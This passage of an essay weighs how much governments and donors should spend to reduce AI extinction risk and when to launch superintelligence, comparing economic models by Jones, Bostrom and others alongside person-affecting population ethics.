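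These percentages are hard to reconcile with the value of life they are based on. Spending 15.8 per cent of income for ten years costs 1.58 years' income. In the baseline, this spending lowers the risk of death from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, or 0.6 of a year's consumption. The model appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's. If the cost is counted for all ten years, the baseline assumptions justify no spending for the sake of people alive today, though they justify some once the extra generation triples the stakes.

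The figure of $100,000 is unaffected, but it is the value of removing the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do. It is more useful to start from the cost. Spending 1 per cent of GDP a year for ten years comes to about $8,500 per American. At $10 million per life, this is worth paying if it lowers each person's chance of dying by at least 0.085 percentage points, about a twelfth of a 1 per cent risk. On Jones's baseline assumptions, the spending would lower it by only 0.03 points. If the risk were 5 per cent and everything else stayed the same, the spending would lower it by 0.17 points, about twice the reduction needed.

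### Average or total welfare in an economic model

Other economists reach even larger sums, but not by counting only the living. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner who cares about all later generations, with a discount for distance in time. The planner must decide whether to accept AI that raises economic growth from 1.75 per cent to 30 per cent a year but might kill everyone. (Jones in an earlier paper, and Bostrom in 2026, ask when such a gamble is worth taking for people alive today.)

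The planner can value each moment by the average welfare of the people then alive, or multiply that average by the size of the population. If the population grows at a steady rate *n* whether or not the AI is built, multiplying by population has the same effect as lowering the discount rate from *ρ* to *ρ* − *n*. With a discount rate of 3 per cent and moderately high risk aversion, the planner who uses averages accepts at most a 0.28 per cent risk of immediate extinction. If the population grew by 2 per cent a year, much faster than today, the planner who uses totals would accept at most 0.22 per cent. The choice makes more difference when extinction is certain but delayed. The planner who uses averages would accept the AI if extinction came at least 196 years after it took over, while the planner who uses totals would require at least 613 years.

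Assumptions about the value of wealth can matter far more than the choice between the two welfare functions. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat more slowly as people get richer, the tolerable immediate risk rises from 0.28 to 45 per cent. The two functions give similar results partly because the "average" one still adds up average welfare across every future moment, so extinction eliminates nearly all value under both. Their results would diverge if AI made the population grow much faster, for instance by creating digital people.

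Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even on the assumption more favourable to wealth, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year for ever to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But the planner's economy grows by 30 per cent a year, so the remaining eighth would exceed all of today's consumption within seven years, and the figure is not an estimate of what a country should spend now.

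### A cost-benefit case for governments

Shulman and Thornley make a more practical proposal in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They consider a package of American programmes against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for the next century are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If the risk is constant, these imply a combined risk of about 1.85 per cent per decade. With a world population below 9 billion, this gives an American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

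They project that the package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, so discounting at 7 per cent a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion.

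Most of these inputs are deliberately unfavourable to the package. If it reduces the risk by 0.5 points, which they consider a better estimate, and life and discounting are given more usual values, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. American agencies infer the value of a life mainly from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, and the studies usually concern changes in risk of around one in 10,000. The package would lower each American's risk by about one in 1,800, so valuing it requires much less extrapolation from those studies than Jones's 1 per cent does.

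The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest input. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the present evidence, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar but do not measure the reduction. With their cautious values, the package would fail a cost-benefit test for Americans alive today if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points.

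AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost. On the same values, that spending would be justified if it cut the risk of catastrophe by one in 50,000, which is a small reduction if the risk is anywhere near Ord's estimate. However, Ord's 10 per cent covers every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, including ones that leave people alive under permanent domination, and a calculation that counts only deaths leaves those out. If people would pay half as much to avoid such a life as to avoid death, as the illustration suggests, the same spending would be justified if it cut the risk of oppression by one in 25,000.

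### What a democracy can ask of its citizens

Shulman and Thornley think governments should stop there, even if the total view is true. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important would have to make enormous sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay scientists large salaries not to work on slightly dangerous technologies, or keep colonies of people underground, cut off from the world and trained to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Voters would not keep such a government in office. They also say that there are moral objections to imposing policies that most citizens reject, and that people alive today might come to distrust anyone who seemed ready to sacrifice them for the future.

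They argue that we would lose little by respecting this limit. Many of the best ways to reduce existential risk, including AI safety research, already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Each further measure also reduces risk by less than it would have alone. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen escapes, and a 10 per cent chance that an escape leads to existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

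This reply works better for someone with modest concern for future people than for a committed total utilitarian. If stopping at the cost-benefit test left extinction risk 0.01 percentage points higher, the expected loss in the illustration would still be 5 billion years of good life. The stronger part of the argument, about legitimacy and trust, does not depend on the lost value being small.

The two approaches also favour different projects. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at 0.1 per cent. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a higher priority for people who count only present lives than for people who also count future ones. Refuges are a lower priority for the first group, because they would save few people alive today, though they might allow humanity to recover. Shulman and Thornley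 would fund refuges only as far as citizens were willing to pay for them out of moral concern. If Americans paid an average of $5 each a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually.

### Does the public think extinction is uniquely bad?

How much citizens would pay depends on whether they see extinction as worse than the deaths it involves. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 study in which Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people whether extinction is uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. Only 23 per cent judged that it is. The proportion rose to 50 per cent among people prompted to think about long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent among those asked to suppose that life in the future would be much better than today.

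The 23 per cent figure fits the claim that most people have limited concern for future generations. The other results suggest that limit is less firm, since a short prompt can change most people's answers. Shulman and Thornley take these results as a sign that public argument could increase support for long-term projects. But people can agree that extinction is uniquely bad without giving anything up, and their answers do not show how much tax they would pay to prevent it. The 77 per cent figure also depends on a promise about the quality of future life that no government could make.

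A 2022 study by Caviola and colleagues, which Shulman and Thornley also cite, found that people tended to judge it good to create happy people. This is some evidence against Broome's belief that neutrality about creating happy lives is the most common intuition. If many voters give future lives some value, a policy that counts only people alive today would give those lives less weight than these voters want.

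### A donor has a harder test

A programme can pass a government's cost-benefit test without being the best use of a donor's money. It passes the American test if it saves American lives for less than about $10 million each. A donor who cares equally about everyone alive should ask whether the same money could save more lives elsewhere.

The same money can usually save more lives elsewhere. GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, estimates in *Our Top Charities* that its 2022–2024 grants saved a life for every $3,500 spent on vitamin A supplements, $4,000 on preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 on cash incentives for childhood vaccination and $5,500 on malaria nets. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $2.2 million for each American life saved. Counting the whole world, it would save 5 million lives in expectation at $80,000 each, or 25 million at $16,000 each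 if it lowered the risk by 0.5 percentage points. The package is cheap by the standards of American regulation, but even these worldwide figures are about 3 to 15 times the cost of saving a life with malaria nets.

Lewis reached a similar verdict in 2018. He assumed that the risk of extinction was 1 per cent over the century, or 0.01 per cent per year, and that $1 billion would cut one year's risk by about a hundredth. Applied to 247 billion years of life, this saves around 330,000 years, at about $3,000 per year of life. The essay's headline figure is a mean of $9,200 (range $1,500 to $26,000), which its conclusion rounds to $10,000. The mean is probably higher because it comes from a model with uncertain inputs, and the cases where money achieves little raise the average cost sharply. At 32.5 years per person, $3,000 and $9,200 per year of life imply about $100,000 and $300,000 per life.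 Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk was unlikely to be the best buy for someone with a person-affecting view, but that it compared well with extra health spending in rich countries.

For AI, the comparison depends mostly on how much spending can lower the risk. Suppose extinction would kill 8 billion people and $1 billion removes some fraction of the risk.

| Fraction of the risk that $1 billion removes | Cost per life if the risk is 1% | Cost per life if the risk is 10% |
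|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | $1,250 | $125 |
| One in 1,000 | $12,500 | $1,250 |
| One in 10,000 | $125,000 | $12,500 |

To match a charity that saves a life for $5,000, spending $1 billion on AI safety must lower the chance of extinction by one in 40,000. To pass the American government's test at $10 million per life, before discounting, it must lower the chance by only one in 3.3 million. Greaves and MacAskill's minimum assumptions are that AI poses a 0.1 per cent risk and that $1 billion removes a hundredth of that risk, which implies a cost of $12,500 per life. Under these assumptions, AI safety was a better use of money than bed nets even with a relatively small future population, but it is a worse one when only people alive today count.

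Someone who accepts Ord's 10 per cent and thinks $1 billion would cut that risk by a thousandth should prefer AI safety to malaria nets, even without giving any weight to future people, but should prefer the nets if they think it would cut the risk by only a ten-thousandth. Neither figure has evidence behind it like the many high-quality studies behind GiveWell's estimate for nets, because nobody has observed how often safety research prevents an extinction. Age and timing also favour the nets. The children they save have more years ahead of them than the average living person, and if extinction is decades away, many of the people it would have killed will already have died of something else.

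This comparison matters most to individual donors and foundations. GiveWell directed $427 million to programmes in 2025, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*, and expects the total to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $40 billion a year. A government that tried to spend that much on malaria nets and vitamin supplements would soon run out of opportunities to save a life for $5,000.

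## Counting only people alive today: when to build superintelligence

Superintelligence is a danger to people alive today, but it might also cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that would otherwise kill most of them. Anyone who counts only these people therefore has reason both to make AI safe before its launch and to launch it soon. Cost-benefit estimates such as Shulman and Thornley's include only the danger.

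### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2024) presents an early model of this trade-off in *The AI Dilemma*, asking when a society should keep using AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. Houlden (2024) explains the model for non-economists and extends it in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*.

In the simplest version, the society chooses how many years to run the AI. Each year of use raises consumption and adds a small chance of extinction. The society should stop when the value of a year of life, in multiples of annual consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk. If AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk each year, it should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. In American surveys, that value is about six, and it rises as people get richer.

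How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number written γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. When γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing has a ceiling. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent annual risk, the stopping rule gives these results:

| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
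|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2.4% |

If the annual risk were 2 per cent, the ratio would be five, which is already below six, so the society should never switch the AI on.

The ceiling limits the risk of death that any amount of wealth can justify. With γ at 2, infinite consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now, so someone who would otherwise keep today's income should accept at most a 14 per cent risk of death to get it. With γ at 1, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain death.

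This ceiling does not apply to longer life, because a year of life keeps its value when people are rich. Jones also considers AI that halves mortality, which raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. Without any growth, a person who values all years equally should accept up to a 50 per cent risk of immediate death for that benefit. Someone who discounts their future by 1 per cent a year should accept up to 25 per cent.

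Jones's fuller model adds up the welfare of everyone ever born, with a discount for later generations, so it is not person-affecting. If AI also increases the population in this model, the welfare of the extra people directly offsets the risk of extinction. A view that counts only people alive today excludes that offset but still includes the whole benefit of lower mortality to those people.

Houlden's first extension weakens the case for taking large risks. Jones's simple version has no growth when the AI is off. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year anyway, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15 in one case, and in another the society should not use the AI at all. Houlden also tests a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. The pause raises the discounted value of the future by up to 3.3 per cent when extra consumption keeps much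 of its value. In most other cases it lowers it by around 0.4 per cent. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but the original code contained an error. Houlden reported in 2025 that, with the error corrected, a pause is worthwhile for some settings.

### Forty years or 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes lifespan central to the trade-off. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

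Bostrom first considers a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, the yearly chance of death would be about 0.07 per cent, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives more expected years of life when

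(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If life expectancy rose only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

The 97 per cent figure assumes that everyone receives the treatment. If only one person in ten did, survivors would have 176 years left on average, and the threshold would be 77 per cent. If only one in a hundred did, the threshold would be 25 per cent. The same thresholds apply if everyone would receive the treatment but superintelligence has only a one in ten, or one in a hundred, chance of being able to develop it.

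These assumptions strengthen the case for safety work too. Cutting the risk at launch by one percentage point gives each living person 14 more expected years, compared with 0.4 if a successful launch left lifespans unchanged. A child saved by a malaria net might also live to benefit from the launch, so this 35-fold increase does not make AI safety 35 times better than nets. Safety work that takes no extra time helps everyone alive, so safety conflicts with the interests of living people only when making AI safer means waiting.

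### How long to wait for safer AI

Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall while people wait. It uses the following quantities:

- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, to match an average of 40 remaining years.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- *p*₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *g* is the fraction of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year, and *r* = −ln(1 − *g*) is the same rate in continuous form.

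After *t* years the risk is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), and the expected remaining years of life for someone alive today are

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch, the chance that the launch succeeds, and the 1,400 years that follow. Expected life is longest with a launch at

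*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately if this is negative.

Suppose the risk today is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Launching now gives each person 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years. Waiting a year carries a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the launch, which takes away 28 expected years, or 27 after counting the year lived while waiting. Each percentage point of risk removed adds 14 years, so a year's wait must remove about 1.9 points to be worthwhile. The first year removes 2 points, which is just enough, but later years remove less. The formula gives a wait of about eight months, with a launch at 18.6 per cent risk.

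Long waits make sense only if the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best wait is zero if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10 per cent, and 1.7 years if it falls by 90 per cent.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

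Bostrom then varies what people care about. The table gives the best wait when the risk falls by 10 per cent a year.

| Assumptions | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Same discount, life after launch twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
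| Same discount, life twice as good, some aversion to risk | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| Same discount, life ten times as good | none | none | 4.1 years | 8.6 years |

Discounting has a larger effect than this table suggests. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years counted at full value, while today's 40 years are worth 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97 to 44 per cent. If safety improves by 1 per cent a year and the initial risk is 50 per cent, discounting changes the best plan from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. How much a person should discount their own later life is a separate judgement that doesn't follow from the facts about AI or from the decision to count only living people.

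The prospect of a better life after launch strengthens the case for launching soon, but only up to a point, because it also makes surviving the launch more important. With a 3 per cent discount rate and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, launching immediately is never best if the initial risk is above about 34 per cent, however good life afterwards would be.

The risk-averse setting accounts for the fact that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. Bostrom takes the degree of risk aversion from health economics studies. Someone that risk-averse would accept the coin toss only if winning multiplied their remaining years by more than about two and a half.

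### Pausing once the system exists

Safety research may go faster once superintelligence exists and researchers can study the real system. Bostrom therefore divides the time after it is built into stages. In the main scenarios, safety work reduces the risk by 70 per cent a year for about four months and by 25 per cent a year for the next twelve months, then much more slowly. The first two stages cut the risk by almost half.

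The resulting pauses are short. If the system existed today, the best pause would be about four months at an initial risk of 5 per cent, 16 months at 20 or 50 per cent, and just over six years at 80 per cent. These figures assume a 3 per cent discount rate, some risk aversion, and that life after launch is twice as good as life before it.

The early burst of progress can be a reason to build faster. Suppose superintelligence would normally take five years, the initial risk is 20 per cent, and safety work before then reduces that risk by 5 per cent a year. The best plan would be to build the system at once, pause for 16 months, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the initial risk is 80 per cent, the best launch date is instead 2.2 years behind schedule. These results depend on the size of the early burst, which Bostrom assumes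 and nobody has measured.

With safety tests, the best launch date depends on the results. In this version of the model, the developer does not know whether the initial risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, and considers each equally likely. The developer runs a new test each time safety work removes another fifth of the risk, and the chance of failing it equals the risk at that time. If the system existed today, the average wait would be 1.4 years for the safest type and 8.9 years for the most dangerous. Tests can lengthen or shorten the average wait. In one scenario they raise it from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lower the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another they shorten it from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. Tests help in both cases because safer systems launch sooner and dangerous ones later, but only if the people in charge are willing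 to act on a failed test.

### The same case with civilisation's survival as the aim

Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis for later work, so the rough calculation here is not his. It keeps the initial risk of 20 per cent, falling by a tenth each year, but the aim is now to maximise the chance that civilisation survives, which matters most on the total view.

Suppose that other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying civilisation in each year before the launch, and that a successful launch removes them. This background hazard is close to Ord's estimates, which leave about 7 per cent a century once AI is taken out. If *h* is the hazard, the chance of survival is

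e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)),

and it is highest at *t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*h* + *r*)/*h*]. That gives a wait of about 29 years and a launch at a risk of about 0.9 per cent.

| Launch after | Risk at launch | Expected years left for people alive today | Chance that civilisation survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 20% | 1,120 | 80% |
| 8 months | 18.6% | 1,121 | 81% |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 1,094 | 88% |
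| 11 years | 6.3% | 1,006 | 93% |
| 29 years | 0.9% | 692 | 96% |

The empirical assumptions about AI are the same in every row, but the two views differ over what is lost by waiting. If only living people count, the loss is the 2.5 per cent of them who die each year. If the aim is civilisation's survival, each year of waiting carries a 0.1 per cent chance of losing everything, and the people who die in the meantime hardly affect the calculation. Delay alone does almost no harm on the total view, so this background hazard is the only reason to stop waiting.

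The middle rows matter to anyone who gives some weight to both aims. An 11-year wait reduces living people's expected years by about a tenth and raises the chance of survival by 12 percentage points compared with the person-affecting optimum.

Damon Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites, has the same structure as the survival calculation. With a background hazard of 0.1 per cent and a risk that falls by a tenth a year, it also implies launching when the risk reaches about 1 per cent. Binder adds that most decision-makers care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that saw a 1 per cent annual chance of its own destruction would launch at a risk of almost 9 per cent. Publishing a safety technique could therefore be dangerous if it lowered the risk enough to tempt such a government but left it too high for humanity as a whole.

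### How fast people actually die

The eight-month answer depends heavily on the death rate, and 2.5 per cent is too high for this purpose. It would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent. The model applies the same death rate every year, so many people die soon and a few live for more than a century. In reality, deaths are concentrated in old age. Both patterns can give an average of 40 remaining years, but far fewer people die during a short delay when deaths follow the real pattern.

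Without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m* − *m*₁)/(*m* + *r*), where *m* is the death rate at that moment. At a death rate of 0.8 per cent, the threshold is about 6 per cent, which the risk in the worked case reaches after 11 years. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, and at 1 per cent a year the wait would be eight to nine years. A planner who counts only these people should therefore wait about a decade rather than eight months. That is still much less than 29 years, but much of the apparent disagreement between the two views comes from a simplification about mortality.

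### Who gains from an early launch

The same formula gives very different best dates for different people. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying each year should want an immediate launch if the risk is below about 48 per cent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so the first years of waiting barely reduce that person's expected lifespan.

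Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off would make the best launch date earlier. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and many of them would not live to see a later one. Poor countries have younger populations, but people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

One reply is that life beyond about 70 adds little, so the old have already had their share and the young have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects this "full cup" view because people restored to health would no longer face the hardships of old age. Even today, very old people often want to go on living. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life to spend the rest of it in excellent health.

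Giving priority to the worse off could also favour delay. Bostrom identifies the worse off by how people's lives would probably go without superintelligence. If priority instead depends on how lives actually turn out, the worst off might be children killed by a failed launch, because their lives would be shorter than those of almost anyone who dies of old age during the delay.

### What Bostrom does not conclude

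Bostrom says that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". It leaves out future generations and what the paper calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. It also assumes that a single planner can set the launch date, whereas real attempts at a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or to secret military programmes. Computing power might build up during the pause and make later progress more sudden. A temporary ban might become permanent. The apparatus needed to enforce it might also push the world towards totalitarianism, in which case an attempt to lower extinction risk would have raised oppression risk.

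Of the options Bostrom discusses, letting the leading developer use its lead to take extra precautions has the fewest such dangers. But the paper puts that lead at a few months, and many of the recommended pauses last longer than a year.

Bostrom does not endorse the person-affecting view either. Commenting under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom calls it one possible component of a more plausible and complex view. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) finds this defence evasive and argues that Bostrom must take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and putting off the impersonal one.

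### A chance that everyone dies, or certain death for most

Bostrom notes that the risk in the models could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that, in the model that compares building superintelligence now with never building it, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is then as bad as the certain death of 97 per cent of people, if survivors in each case live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain deaths monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the 97 per cent chance of extinction is worse, because the surviving 3 per cent could have descendants.

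Bostrom replied that the 97 per cent figure shows only when a launch increases life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. Killing a random group of people might also differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the expected numbers were the same, and some people object to the second deal's very unequal outcomes. These replies explain why someone might find the second deal worse, but they appeal to considerations outside the model, so the comparison is a good reason not to treat expected years of life as a complete guide to the decision.

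The same commenter suspected that a planner who counted only the living would postpone the launch forever. If the best plan today is to wait three years, and new people keep replacing those who die, a new calculation next year might again give a wait of three years. This does not happen in Bostrom's basic model, because the best time to launch is when the risk falls to a fixed level, and each year of safety work brings that time a year closer. Under realistic death rates, births keep the population younger than the group counted in the first calculation, but this moves the date by only a year or two.

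Endless delay is more likely if power always lies with people who have time to wait, a possibility Bostrom raises in a footnote. A ruling group of healthy adults might prefer to wait decades, and by the time they grew old, another healthy group could have replaced them.

### Consent, children and the future of humanity

Jan Kulveit, another commenter, objected that besides long and pleasant lives, living people want their children to do well, and many want humanity to continue. Bostrom replied that concern for children and grandchildren favours waiting, while concern for parents and grandparents favours haste, so the two roughly cancel. He said that wishes about humanity's survival belong in the impersonal analysis.

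The second part of this reply is weak. If a living person wants humanity to survive, that wish belongs to someone the person-affecting view already counts. Leaving it out follows from a separate assumption, that people's interests consist only of the length and quality of their own lives. Including the wish can change the result a great deal. One commenter re-ran the basic model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. The wait in the worked case rose from eight months to 11 years, and every wait in Bostrom's main table grew by at least four years. If people would give up half, every wait was at least 28 years. Nobody has measured how much people would give up.

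Häggström mainly demands consent, because a developer who launches superintelligence risks everyone's life, while a patient who chooses risky surgery risks only their own. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which Häggström thinks is probably too strict, but he considers agreement from a solid majority a reasonable minimum. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. When Kulveit made a similar complaint, Bostrom answered that one can study a trade-off to inform a choice without deciding who should make it.

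That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but not of acting on it without asking the people affected. A majority vote would not fully solve the problem, because the best date varies so much with age and health. An older majority could impose a risk on young people who would rather wait.

### Other routes to longer life

The case for haste is weaker if people can live much longer without superintelligence. Several commenters pointed to medical research on ageing and to cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. One complained that Bostrom calculates the effect of such breakthroughs without estimating how likely they are.

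Suppose the system exists today with an initial risk of 80 per cent. If the death rate falls to 1/1,400 before launch, the best pause rises from just over six years to 18, or to 34 with a 1.5 per cent discount rate. In the basic model, which has neither discounting nor an improvement in the quality of life, a planner would then have no reason to accept any risk, because the launch would not lengthen anyone's life.

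Bostrom agrees that progress in cryonics or longevity research would justify a longer wait, but notes that very few people sign up for cryonics and that longevity research has so far been slow. AI short of superintelligence might speed up that research, which Bostrom sees as another reason to pause late rather than early. It could equally be a reason to use weaker AI for medicine and build superintelligence later. Which plan is better depends mostly on how much medicine can achieve without superintelligence, an empirical question.

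### Fates other than death

All these models assume that a failed launch kills everyone. Bostrom points out that AI with the wrong goals might leave some people alive, which could make an even higher chance of such an AI tolerable. But a LessWrong commenter noted that survivors might live in inescapable servitude under whoever controlled the AI. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the successful future would be good, the highest chance of failure at which launching now is better than never launching would fall from 97 per cent to 49 per cent.

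Long lives also change how the three risks rank when only people alive today count. Compared with a successful launch, extinction would deprive eight billion people of 1,400 years each, or 11.2 trillion years in total. A regime that halved the value of those years would be as bad as the loss of 5.6 trillion. Oppression would therefore still be half as bad as extinction, but both would be 35 times worse than when people had only 40 years to lose. The change is greater for suffering risk, which had no weight in the original illustration. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, about 87 per cent of the people alive at a successful launch would still be alive two centuries later. A suffering catastrophe that began then could harm them, and that harm would count even on the narrowest person-affecting view.

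## Views that care how future people fare but not how many there are

If people alive today lived much longer, a narrow view would cover more of the future, but it would still leave out anyone born after the choice. On that view, a dictatorship that mistreated only people born under it would be no worse than a free society. Some philosophers who share Narveson's neutrality about making happy people have therefore turned to the wide view, on which it matters how well later people fare, whoever they turn out to be. On the wide view, lasting oppression ranks far above extinction as a risk.

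### What pushes people off the narrow view

The main objection to narrow views is the non-identity problem, since they imply that there is nothing wrong with Parfit's policy of depletion. Many narrow theorists accept that result. In Thornley's classification of the literature in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, more of the recent theories are narrow than wide.

The result is harder to accept than it looks. *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, by Thornley (writing as EJT, 2024), presents an argument by the philosopher Tomi Francis in which Adam already exists and one new person will exist.

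| Outcome | Adam | Eve | Steve |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 99 | 100 | not created |
| E | 100 | 99 | not created |
| F | 99 | not created | 1 |

D and E are equally good, because the only difference between them is that two people swap levels. Even a narrow theorist should agree that E is better than F, since Adam is the only person in both and is better off in E. So D is better than F, even though the only difference is that the new person is happy Eve in D and barely happy Steve in F.

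A narrow theorist can accept that creating Eve is better and still hold that creating Steve is permissible. Thornley objects with a case in which we can create Amy with a wellbeing of 1 or Bobby with a wellbeing of 100, and then adds a third option of creating both at 10. If creating Amy alone is still permissible, we may choose it even though the third option is better for Amy, also gives Bobby a good life and treats them equally. If creating both is permissible, we may lower Bobby's wellbeing from 100 to 10 so that Amy can have a mediocre life.

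The remaining possibility is that we must create Bobby alone. Then adding an option that nobody may choose makes it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before. Thornley compares this to the story in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. This result is odd, but it is probably the least bad of the three.

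### Meacham's way of matching people

A wide view needs a rule for comparing people across outcomes that contain different populations. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* develops one in detail. On this theory, an outcome harms people if it leaves them with less wellbeing than they would have in another available outcome, and the harm is the size of the gap. Not existing counts as zero wellbeing in this comparison, so a miserable life is a harm. But nobody is harmed in an outcome where they don't exist. An option is permissible if no other option does less total harm.

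Meacham applies this to Parfit's case of a 14-year-old girl who wants a baby. If she has one now, the child will have a hard life, at a wellbeing of 5. If she waits until she is 21, she will have a different child, at 10. Treated as separate people, neither child is harmed. Meacham therefore pairs people up before measuring harm:

1. Everyone who exists before the choice is paired with themselves.
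2. As many of the remaining people as possible are paired, one to one, with people in the other outcome.
3. If several pairings fit, the one that gives the outcome the least harm applies.

The mother is the same person in both outcomes, and the child in one is paired with the child in the other. Having the child now does 5 units of harm and waiting does none, so she should wait.

The same method avoids the repugnant conclusion. In a choice between ten people at 100 and any larger number at 1, ten members of the larger population have counterparts in the smaller one who are 99 units better off. Choosing the larger population therefore does 990 units of harm, however many people it contains, and choosing the smaller one does none.

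The pairing is artificial, because two children born seven years apart may have little in common beyond their mother. In larger cases, the paired people may have nothing in common. Meacham defends the pairing mostly by its results, and concedes that it would be reasonable to call the theory only "person-affecting-ish".

Under this theory, whether an option is permissible also depends on what other options are available. If the only choice is between creating nobody and creating someone at welfare level 5, both are permissible. If we could also create the same person at level 10, creating them at level 5 becomes wrong. This is how Meacham avoids Broome's argument that neutrality makes a life at level 5 exactly as good as a life at level 100.

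### Extinction and oppression change places

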